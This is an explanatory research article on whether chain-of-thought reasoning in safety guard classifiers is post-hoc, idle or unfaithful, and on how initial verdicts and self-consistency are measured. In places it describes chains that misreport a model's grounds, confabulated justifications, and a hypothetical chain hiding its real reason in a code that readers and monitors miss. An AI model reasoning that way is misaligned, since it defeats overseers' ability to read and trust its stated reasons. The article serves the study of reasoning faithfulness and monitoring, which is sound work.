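# Post-hoc rationalisation and genuine reasoning in chain-of-thought classifiers: self-consistency as a measurable property

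## Classifiers that reason before they decide, and three meanings of post-hoc reasoning

A guard model is a classifier that screens users' prompts to another language model, or that model's replies, and gives each a label such as "harmful" or "unharmful". Many guard models return only the label, but a growing number first write a few sentences of reasoning, called a chain of thought (chain, for short). The chain reads like the reasoning that led to the label, but it may instead justify a label that the model would have given anyway. Researchers call such a justification post-hoc reasoning or post-hoc rationalisation.

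Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, made the suspicion measurable. Na calls a reasoning guard self-consistent if its label after reasoning almost always matches the label it would have given without reasoning, and argues that a well-known guard model is self-consistent and that its reasoning therefore hardly ever corrects a mistake. How much this shows depends partly on what "post-hoc" means. Researchers use the term for three claims, none of which implies another: that the answer was fixed before the chain of thought began, that the chain has no effect on the answer, and that the chain misreports the reasons for the answer.

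### From input to verdict

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the guard model that much later work uses as its reference case. The model's input, x, is a user's prompt together with the reply of the model it protects. The guard model writes a reasoning chain, r, and then outputs y, a set of three binary labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses or complies. For the prompt "How do I kill a stuck Python process?", the chain might note that "kill" here means ending a program, that the user wants routine technical help, and that nobody is at risk. The model would then label the prompt "unharmful".

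A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and a program picks one. The verdict token comes out of the same process as the chain, with the finished chain now part of the input. Na writes the whole as

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

where P(r | x) is itself a product, over the tokens of the chain, of each token's probability given the tokens before it. In words: the chance of getting this chain and this label is the chance that the model writes this chain for this input, times the chance that it gives this label once input and chain both stand before it.

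The formula is the ordinary product rule of probability and reflects only the order in which the model writes the chain and the label. It would still hold if P(y | x, r) were the same for every chain the model might write, in which case the chain would contribute nothing to the label.

Label-only classifiers compute P(y | x) directly. Some are language models that output the label immediately. Na's guard, LeanGuard, is a smaller network of 395 million parameters. It reads the whole input in a single pass and feeds the result to three output units, one per label, so it cannot write a chain of thought.

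The program that picks tokens can always take the most probable one, or it can sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. When it samples, a setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are drawn with probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce a different chain on each run, and sometimes a different label.

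The probability of the verdict token also serves as a score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) lets a model finish its chain of thought, then appends the opening of the verdict field and measures the probabilities that the next token is "Safe" or "Unsafe", scaled to sum to 1. The default rule flags an input whose unsafe score exceeds 0.5, but an operator can set a stricter threshold.

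Researchers can also examine a model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model processes its input. By reading or altering these activations, they can look for a verdict before the model has written any of its chain of thought.

Papers in this literature often report two measures of performance, F1 and the false-positive rate. For example, a guard might receive 1,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful, and flag 90, of which 80 are harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful inputs it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 84 on a scale of 0 to 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard wrongly flags, here 10 out of 900, or 1.1%. Most papers use F1 as their main measure, but operators often care more about false positives because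 most traffic is harmless. A guard that blocks 1% of a million harmless prompts a day blocks 10,000 of them. Chegini and colleagues therefore report recall at a threshold strict enough to hold the false-positive rate to 1%.

### What a chain buys and what it costs

Liu, Gao and colleagues criticised label-only guards for limited accuracy, for giving no explanation, and for coping badly with types of harm outside their fixed categories. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.09 over three tasks, against 63.25 for LLaMA Guard 3, a label-only guard built on the same base model, but the two guards also differ in their training data. When Na trained a smaller base model twice on the same examples, it scored 81.35 with reasoning chains and 81.42 with labels alone. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning generally raised accuracy, but in their fine-tuned safety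 classifier it cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Since the accuracy benefit is in dispute, the case for chains depends more on their value as explanations and on how well they help guards handle new types of harm.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers its policy from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy itself. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy along with the content and reason about how the policy applies. For OpenAI, the main advantage is flexibility, since a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends these models where harms are new, examples are scarce, or an explainable label matters more than a fast one. It also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

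A human reviewer can also check the explanation itself. Liu, Gao and colleagues took cases in which GuardReasoner contradicted the dataset's label, showed three annotators the model's prediction and explanation, and asked them to label again. The annotators agreed in 93.8% of cases, and on the corrected labels the 8B model's F1 for harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. Some of the original labels were surely wrong. But the annotators revisited only cases that had counted against the model, so its score could hardly fall, and a persuasive explanation might have swayed them whether or not it gave the model's actual reasons.

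Reasoning before deciding takes more time and computation. GuardReasoner's 8B version writes about 260 tokens per query, while a label-only model with the same training inputs writes 17. Na estimates that GuardReasoner needs about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard, using a formula that counts every new token as a fresh pass over the whole input. This overstates the computation for models that store earlier results, as deployed ones generally do. Measured times are a better guide, though they vary with the set-up. Liu, Gao and colleagues measured a rise from 13.87 to 35.77 milliseconds per query on software built for fast serving. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 792 milliseconds for the same guard and 29 for LLaMA Guard 3 when processing eight inputs at a time. At OpenAI, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches, even though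 small, fast classifiers first decide which content needs it.

These costs have led developers to separate the explanation from the decision. The measurements below come from Liu, Li and colleagues. The guards differ in training data, base model and design, so the differences in F1 do not isolate the effect of the chain of thought.

| Design | Example | Mean F1 | Time to label | Extra time for an explanation |
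|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, loose label mapping | 84.52 | 54 ms | gives none |
| Chain, then label | GuardReasoner-8B | 83.95 | 792 ms | already written |
| Label, then explanation | ThinkGuard-8B | 78.55 | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
| Reasoning in hidden activations, explanation on request | REALGUARD-8B | 84.91 | 57 ms | 245 ms |

REALGUARD feeds its hidden activations back in as input for a few steps instead of writing out its reasoning, and a separate small model writes an explanation on request. LR-GUARD, the subject of *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), works similarly. In most tests it beat its teacher, a guard that writes out its chain of thought. Guards of this type produce the explanation after the verdict by design, so the explanation is clearly not the cause of the verdict. Another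 language model judged up to 87.73% of REALGUARD's explanations acceptable, but an acceptable explanation may not accurately describe what produced the label.

### Timing, idleness and unfaithfulness

The claim about timing is that the answer was already fixed when the chain began. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use "post-hoc" in this sense in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Their usage is close to that of Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the paper from which research on chains of thought took the term. Testing this claim requires a way to read the answer early.

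A chain is idle if it has no causal effect on the classifier's answer, so deleting or replacing it leaves the label unchanged. In the notation above, P(y | x, r) does not vary with r.

A chain is unfaithful if it misreports the grounds that produced the answer. This is the hardest of the claims to test, because a tester would need to know the real grounds. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that people have only fragments of that knowledge for large language models. The claim also matters most to anyone who reads chains for explanations, as many researchers do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains (244 of 1,000) also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Omission is milder than misreporting. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*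 that a common test confuses the two, because it counts a chain as unfaithful whenever the chain leaves out a planted hint that influenced the answer, even though any short account of a large computation has to leave things out.

Invented cases show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. In one, an experienced judge opens a shoplifting file, finds the receipt, and sees at once that the charge fails. The judge then writes two pages explaining that the accused had paid. Writing them did not affect the decision, which was already made, but they state the true grounds for it. A model can be in the same position. In nostalgebraist's account, one process inside the model feeds into both the chain and the answer, so the chain accurately records reasoning that finished before the writing began.

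Suppose a parent asks about the right dose of paracetamol for a toddler, and a guard model would label the question "unharmful" if it used no chain. Instead, its chain states that paracetamol is a controlled drug, infers that the user wants it illegally, and ends in "harmful". The label was not fixed when the chain began, the chain determined it, and the chain states the premise that the label depends on. The reasoning is therefore not post-hoc in any sense, but the label is wrong. Chegini and colleagues show a similar case in a real model, which first gave a harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe and gave it 99% by the end of its chain.

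In the third case, by contrast, the verdict is right but all three complaints apply. A guard must decide whether a reply complied with a request for malware. The reply refused, and the guard would have output "refusal" without a chain. In its chain, the guard mistakes a sentence from the user's prompt for part of the reply, and the steps that follow lead to "compliance". It still outputs "refusal". The answer was fixed early, the chain had no effect, and the written steps misreport the grounds for the verdict, since they support the opposite label.

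Other combinations are less obvious. Suppose a guard has no early leaning on some input and gives each label a probability of one half, whatever chain it writes. The chain then has no effect on the answer, even though the answer wasn't settled in advance. Or suppose an early leaning towards "harmful" determines which facts the guard includes in the chain, and the verdict token then depends on those facts. The answer was fixed early, but it still depends on the chain, and a different chain would produce a different label. Cox and colleagues report results that fit this second case. On a task about spotting anachronisms, they could predict each model's final answer almost perfectly from its activations before the chain, but more than half the answers changed in every model when they substituted a chain with a misleading argument. A chain can also affect the answer in a way that readers can't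 see. nostalgebraist imagines a chain that gives one ground for an answer in plain words and another in a code that readers miss.

Published work often moves from one of these claims to another without separating them. Na starts with evidence that the label is fixed before the chain and then asks whether the reasoning contributes at all, which is a step from timing to idleness. The step from idleness to unfaithfulness is just as common. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues use the answer's dependence on the chain as a proxy for faithfulness, and the judge with the receipt fails by that measure. But Lanham and colleagues themselves write that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, and that reasoning which is not post-hoc may be unfaithful. Usefulness is a separate question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied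 nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks and often found models still writing after they had in effect committed to an answer. It concludes that a chain can improve accuracy without showing when the model reached its answer.

### Whether post-hoc reasoning is a fault

Cox and colleagues defend post-hoc reasoning as efficient. A model's first belief is the label to which it gives high probability before its chain of thought. If that belief is strong and correct, working out the answer again from scratch wastes computation. If the chain goes wrong halfway, returning to the first belief is better than following the error to its conclusion, as in the malware case.

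nostalgebraist makes a related point with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people in Paris speak most, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time for the last word. "Italian" would fit the argument you have just heard yourself make; "French" would be true. Tests that plant errors in a chain and count a model as unfaithful when it ignores them give the better mark to "Italian". The analogy has force against those tests. It has less against reasoning that a model writes unaided, where nobody else supplied the bad step.

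The defence depends on how accurate the first belief is compared with a chain written without regard to it. Suppose there are two labels, the first belief is right on 95% of inputs, such a chain would be right on 85%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the first belief is right about 77% of the time, so keeping it is the better policy. If the first belief is right on only 70% of inputs, that figure drops to 29%, and keeping it is less accurate than following the chain. Even in the first case, the policy corrects none of the 5% of inputs that the first belief gets wrong, which are the inputs where someone might have wanted a chain.

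The case against post-hoc reasoning concerns those inputs. Cox and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers by altering their activations during the chain. When the answer changed, the chain often failed in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model states a falsehood that supports the wrong answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. The experimenters induced these wrong answers in fairly small models, so the results show how a chain can support a wrong answer, but not how often this happens without intervention.

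When a guard model gives a wrong label, a reviewer can catch the error more easily if the stated premises are true than if the chain is confabulated. A confabulated chain looks fine to anyone who does not already know the facts, and it makes the wrong verdict more convincing than a bare label would. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI warns of a related problem in its own guards, whose chains can contain invented policy language that is not in the developer's policy. If the invented rule caused the verdict, the chain accurately records the mistake and is useful to a reviewer. But correcting the rule does not address what caused the verdict if the model added it afterwards as support. Na grants that a readable rationale has value for audits even when it never changes a verdict, but that value is doubtful when the rationale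 is unfaithful.

The defence of post-hoc reasoning depends on a first belief that is usually right. A guard's first belief may well be right on ordinary traffic, but guards, unlike most classifiers, also face users who look for prompts that make a harmful request seem innocent at first sight. On those prompts, a guard's first belief is likely to be wrong much more often than its average score suggests.

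## The initial verdict and how it is read

A reasoning classifier outputs only the verdict that follows its chain. To find out whether the chain changed anything, a researcher needs to know which label the model would have given beforehand. Na defines this initial verdict, written ŷ0, as

ŷ0 = argmax_y P(y | x)

which is the label y with the highest probability given the input x alone. For a model that writes before it answers, however, P(y | x) can mean two different things, and they can yield different labels.

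### Two meanings of P(y | x)

Taken literally, the initial verdict is the label to which the model assigns the higher probability when it must answer straight after the input, without writing a chain. We call this the no-chain verdict. Formally, it is the label y that maximises P(y | x, ∅), where x is the input and ∅ is an empty chain.

The other meaning comes from adding up the joint probability of chain and label over every chain the model could write, which leaves the probability of the label by itself:

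P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The averaged verdict is the label with the highest average probability across chains, with each chain weighted by how often the model writes it. Summing over all possible chains is impossible, but a researcher can sample some and take the most common label. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this majority vote to improve accuracy, and describes it as marginalising out the reasoning paths. The method is unrelated to Na's condition of the same name. The vote is a good estimate when chains end in near-certain verdicts, but can be wrong otherwise. If 60% of chains give "harmful" a probability of 0.55 and the rest give it 0.10, the vote returns "harmful" although its average probability is only 0.37.

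The averaged verdict is not prior to reasoning at all. It is the label the model usually reaches after reasoning.

In an invented example, a user asks for the quietest way to take out the guards in mission three. Without a chain, a guard model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.60. When it writes a chain, 70% of its chains mention that the question is about a video game, and the probability of "harmful" drops to 0.05. The other 30% omit this, and the probability rises to 0.95. The average over chains is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32, so the no-chain verdict is "harmful" and the averaged verdict is "unharmful".

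The choice between the no-chain verdict and the averaged verdict determines which runs count as overturned. Compared with the no-chain verdict, the label changes in the 70% of runs where the chain mentions the video game, and each change corrects a mistake. Compared with the averaged verdict, those runs show no change, and the 30% that missed the game count as overturned. If every chain mentioned the game, reasoning would correct the guard on every run, but no run would differ from the averaged verdict.

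Na describes the initial verdict, ŷ0, as the answer the model would give from x alone, which fits the no-chain verdict. The model then draws its chain from P(r | x, ŷ0), so ŷ0 must exist before the chain. But Na's main measurement compares only verdicts that come after a chain. Na resamples the chain, takes a majority vote, and finds that the verdict changes on 5.08% of inputs.

For an ideal reasoner the two quantities would be equal, because both estimate the probability of the same label given the same input. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proved that they differ in a simple case. Their model learns about a row of variables, each influencing the next, from data that shows only neighbours together. When asked directly about two distant variables, which it has never seen together, it gives every value the same probability. If it works through the variables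 in between, it can combine links it has learned. Its estimate is then a mixture of the true probability, with weight λ, and the uniform guess. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 and λ is 0.7, the direct estimate is 0.50 and the stepwise estimate is 0.78. Their everyday example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name Paris and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of Paris. Similarly, a guard's two verdicts should differ most when a prompt requires it to connect facts that rarely appear together, such as a new slang term and the effects of the drug it refers to.

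### Demanding the label at once

The obvious way to get the no-chain verdict is to force it by adding text that closes the reasoning section and opens the verdict field, then reading the probabilities of the labels. This measures P(y | x, ∅) exactly. But if a model was trained always to reason, its training included almost no empty chains, so the label it gives without a chain may have little to do with any leaning it has when it reasons normally.

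Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, measured how much a forced answer can differ from an unforced one. They gave models the first 10% of a chain of thought on a mathematics problem, then either let the model continue freely eight times or added words demanding the final answer. Qwen3-32B, in its thinking mode, reached the right answer in at least six of eight continuations on 70% of problems, but only 34% of its forced answers were right. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 92.4% and 22.0%. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. All eight of Qwen3-32B's continuations got this right, but its forced answer was 50.

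Wang and Zhu's results don't establish their subtitle's claim that models know the answer before they can say it. A free continuation carries out the rest of the reasoning, so eight correct continuations may show only that the model can solve the problem, perhaps even from the question alone. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the opening tokens with random ones, the success rate of the continuations fell by only 2.8 percentage points. They take this as evidence of a deeply embedded answer, but a model that solved the problem afresh would give the same result. Elsewhere they call their measure behavioural and say it supports no conclusion about internal states. On that more cautious reading, they found that, a tenth of the way into the chain, something close to the averaged verdict often disagrees with a forced one.

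A guard with two labels can fall back on a default when it is forced to answer without a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that some models favour one answer option whatever the question, which inflates the agreement between answers with and without a chain. Suppose a guard always returns "unharmful" when forced, and returns "unharmful" on 90% of traffic after reasoning. The two verdicts agree 90% of the time, although the forced one carries no information about the input.

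### Training a model to answer both ways

One remedy is to train the model to answer directly as well as with a chain of thought. Hybrid models learn both modes, and an instruction in the prompt selects one. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model this way and uses its direct answer as the verdict it would have given without a chain.

The remedy works only if the mode suppresses reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found that it often does not. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens on average in its no-thinking mode, while a comparable model with no thinking mode wrote 1,729. Qwen3-8B left the reasoning section empty but reasoned in the visible answer, with words such as "wait". A second language model, acting as judge, found reasoning in 92–100% of the no-thinking answers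 from three Qwen3 models. Turning thinking off still lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 24%. A guard can avoid this problem by giving its label first, because text written after a label cannot affect it.

Even a clean no-reasoning mode may not reveal which verdict the model leans towards at the start of a chain. Training on direct answers teaches the model to classify as well as it can in one step, and the resulting answer may be better than its initial leaning when a chain will follow. The mode does show how well the same model classifies without a chain, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether chains are worth the extra computation. Na's label-only guards are even less direct evidence of the initial leaning, since they are separately trained models with different weights.

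### Cutting the chain short

A researcher can also stop the chain partway and ask for the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) designed the version of this test that later studies adapt. They sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Most chains were three to six sentences long. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, then asked for the single most likely answer with the same wording as after a complete chain.

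The measure was how often the early answer matched the answer after the full chain. This match rate is plotted against the share of the chain the model had seen, and the area above the curve summarises how much the answer changed. An area of 0 means the early answer never differed from the final one.

| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
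| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks, including ARC Easy, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. How often it changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, chains changed many answers but barely affected accuracy. AQuA questions have five options, so the 28% accuracy without the chain is not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Many of the answers that changed on AQuA were therefore probably guesses, and the chain was supplying an answer more than revising one.

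When the chain is cut before its first sentence, the model gives its no-chain verdict. Lanham and colleagues used this form of the test to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after the chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They had expected this, since a larger model can more often reach the answer without a chain.

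Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the method to Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason and write much longer chains. They made the model answer before the chain and after every sentence in it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed on only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average across tasks. Answers almost never changed when the model had to pick a software tool, but they changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions.

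The forced answers were also unstable. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, each chain contained about three brief flips, in which the answer changed and then returned within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues therefore smooth the record by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences. A single reading taken before the chain cannot be smoothed this way, so some apparent revisions will be due to noise in that reading.

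The result also depends on the point from which tokens are counted. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from the first trial answer that matches the final one, and finds that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after that point in five models. This rule includes chance matches, even if the model later switches to another answer and then returns. Datta and colleagues avoid this problem by counting from the last change of answer.

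All these tests measure what a model concludes from an unfinished chain of thought when told to stop. A forced answer that matches the final one is decent evidence that the rest of the chain wasn't needed. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the interruption may have caused it.

### Reading the answer from activations

A linear probe avoids the interruption. Researchers record a model's activations at a chosen token for many inputs, label each recording with the answer the model eventually gave, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the answers. They can then use the same weights to predict the model's answer to a new input before the model writes it. Cox and colleagues used activations from just before the chain of thought began, and on most tasks their probes scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

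A probe detects information that predicts the answer, but that information is not necessarily a decision. If a bank officer rejects nearly everyone with a low income, an observer who sees the income on the form can predict the outcome before the officer opens the file. Similarly, a guard's activations will encode that a prompt mentions explosives, and most such prompts end up labelled "harmful". In Na's own results, LeanGuard classifies well without a chain, so the input must contain most of the information needed to predict a guard's verdict. A probe could detect that information whether or not the guard had reached a verdict.

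Cox and colleagues think their probes recover general concepts, such as implausibility, rather than a dedicated feature for "my answer is A". They still consider it reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer when, in context, it is enough for an observer to infer what the model will answer. That usage is defensible, but it sets a weak standard, which income on a loan form would also meet. A harder test would use inputs like the video-game question, where the wording suggests one label and the final verdict is the other. If a probe still predicts the final verdict on those inputs, it is detecting more than the topic.

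The same doubt applies to Na's probe. Na fitted it at the token where the guard gives its verdict, then applied it to earlier tokens in the chain. The probe's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both at an early token and at the end, and Na concludes that the verdict was fixed before the guard wrote the chain. But the confidence would also stay constant if the probe were detecting the topic of the prompt, which doesn't change as the chain goes on.

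Failed probes are also ambiguous. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final choice among four options from single tokens at any point in its chain. A linear probe got 31.85% right, barely above chance. An attention probe, which learns to weight and combine the activations of all tokens so far, got 87.98%. The information was there, but a linear probe on one token couldn't extract it. As a control, they trained the same attention probe on random labels, and it got only 28.24%. This makes it unlikely that the probe was computing the answers itself, although it does not show that the model had made a decision.

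### Easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana and colleagues examined when a chain of thought lags behind the model's beliefs. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

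The researchers predicted the final answer at points throughout each chain in three ways. They used the attention probe, forced the model to answer, and used a monitor, a separate language model that was given only the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, they call the reasoning performative. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from the company where most of the team works, adds that the word is not meant to imply deception.

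To measure this, they divided each chain into steps of 5% of its length and compared how fast each method's accuracy rose. A difference near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe or the forced answer improved.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
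| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the easier test, the probe was often right from the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% at the first step and never fell below that. On the harder test, GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. This difference between the tests was much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, which showed a noticeable gap between probe and monitor even on GPQA-Diamond.

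Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and reused them on GPQA-Diamond, so poor transfer could have made early answers on the harder test look less readable than they were. But the forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern. Stopping early gives a further check. Goodfire reports that ending DeepSeek-R1's chains once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, but saved only 33% on GPQA-Diamond, with no loss of accuracy.

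The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The monitor was instructed to return "N/A" when unsure and to treat discussion of an option as neutral, so it will lag behind the probe when a chain examines four options before choosing, even if the examination matters. The probe's early confidence can also shift to another answer. On one question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2, then moved to a different option at step 38, when the chain mentioned that the question was about Python 3. Backtracking and second thoughts of this kind were about twice as frequent per step in chains without steady high confidence as in chains with it (0.045 against 0.020), which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent timing between a written reconsideration and a shift in the probe.

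Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Averaged over the whole chain, probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The small models' answers emerged later, possibly because the test was harder for them. Their forced answers were also less reliable. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced-answer accuracy even dropped in the second half of the chain, when the model had more reasoning to draw on. They suspect that the abrupt stop puts small models in an unfamiliar situation. GuardReasoner's models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, are at the small end of this range. For guards of that size, a forced label is weak evidence about the initial verdict unless a probe or a trained no-reasoning mode gives the same label.

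## The self-consistency condition and what follows from it

A researcher who has a trustworthy reading of a guard's initial verdict, ŷ0, can ask how often the final verdict, ŷ, matches it. Na calls a guard self-consistent if

Pr[ŷ = ŷ0] ≥ 1 − ε

for some small number ε. The share of cases in which the two verdicts differ is the overturn rate, so the condition caps the overturn rate at ε. With ε = 0.05, reasoning changes at most 5% of verdicts.

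Na shows in Observation 1 that if a guard is self-consistent, its chain overturns a wrong initial verdict with probability at most ε. The chain also contains no information about the true label that the input lacks (I(Y; R | X) = 0). Na concludes that reasoning adds "neither information nor error-correction". The algebra takes one line, as Na admits, and the observation matters only if real guards meet the condition. As evidence that they do, Na reports that resampling the chain changed 5.08% of verdicts.

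Even if a guard meets the condition, the conclusion is too strong. A guard that keeps 95% of its initial verdicts can still correct more than a quarter of the wrong ones, and a chain that adds no information can make the right label easier to compute.

### Two other things called self-consistency

The best-known use of the term is for the majority vote over sampled chains in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Given m chains, the vote returns the answer

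argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

Here a_i is the answer of chain i, and 1(a_i = a) is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. With 40 chains per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The vote compares the chains' final answers with one another, whereas Na's condition compares the final verdict with the initial, no-chain verdict. The chains can therefore agree without meeting Na's condition if they all overturn the initial verdict in the same way.

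Self-consistency does limit how often resampled chains disagree. If a guard with two labels departs from its initial verdict on some input with probability p, two independent chains for that input end in different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over inputs, this resample disagreement, φ, is at most 2ε(1 − ε) for a guard that is self-consistent at an ε below one half. For ε = 0.05 the limit is 9.5%. A guard with a higher φ cannot be self-consistent at that ε, but a low φ does not show that a guard is self-consistent.

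Agreement between chains is also weaker evidence of correctness than the voting method assumes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, eight times per problem on five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. Thinking raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Thinking also made errors rarer, so voting did not become less useful overall. When a guard has only two labels, wrong verdicts on the same input always coincide, because there is only one wrong label. Voting therefore helps only on inputs where most chains already end in the right label.

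People also call a chain self-consistent when its argument supports its own conclusion, whatever the initial verdict was. For example, a guard might initially lean towards "harmful", write a chain that argues for "unharmful", and then answer "unharmful". The chain is self-consistent in this sense, even though the guard overturned its initial verdict.

Na's reason for expecting guards to be self-consistent depends on conflating these two properties. GuardReasoner learned from chains written to support the correct label, and Na infers that this training pushes the final verdict towards the initial one. But the training directly rewards chains that fit the correct label, and such a chain would overturn a wrong initial verdict. The training objective therefore does not guarantee that a guard meets Na's condition, so this has to be measured.

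### Every input, or inputs on average

The condition does not specify whether the probability applies to each input separately or to all inputs on average. On the per-input reading, the guard keeps its initial verdict with probability at least 1 − ε on every input, and the only randomness is in which chain it writes. On the average reading, the overturn rate averaged over all inputs is at most ε, and some inputs may have a much higher rate.

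Observation 1 follows directly from the per-input reading of the self-consistency condition. If the condition holds for every input, it holds for those with wrong initial verdicts, so the guard overturns at most a fraction ε of those verdicts.

On the average reading it does not follow. The overturned verdicts make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs, but all of them could be wrong ones. The share of wrong verdicts that the guard overturns can therefore be as high as

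ε / Pr[ŷ0 wrong]

or 1, if that ratio is greater than 1.

If 180 of 1,000 inputs get wrong initial verdicts and ε = 0.05, the guard may overturn up to 50 verdicts. With two labels, overturning a wrong verdict always corrects it. The table shows the best result reasoning could achieve under each reading.

| | Per-input reading | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts corrected, at most | 9 of 180 (5%) | 50 of 180 (28%) |
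| Initial errors that remain, at least | 171 | 130 |
| Accuracy after reasoning, at most | 82.9% | 87.0% |

Real guards probably fall between these two cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 inputs are borderline, and the guard overturns its first verdict on 41% of them but on only 1% of the rest. The overall overturn rate is still 5%. If half of the borderline verdicts were wrong at first, the guard corrects about 22 of the 180 errors, or 12%. That is more than twice what Observation 1 allows, and it requires nothing unusual, only that overturns and errors are both more common among the borderline inputs.

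Observation 1 is true on average, in the sense that the chance of drawing an input whose initial verdict is both wrong and overturned is at most ε. Na's resampling result is a share of all test inputs, so at best it supports this average reading. But this reading limits corrections to 5% of inputs, not 5% of errors, so the reasoning could still correct a large share of the errors. Na's conclusion requires a low overturn rate among the wrong initial verdicts, which a researcher with a labelled test set could measure directly.

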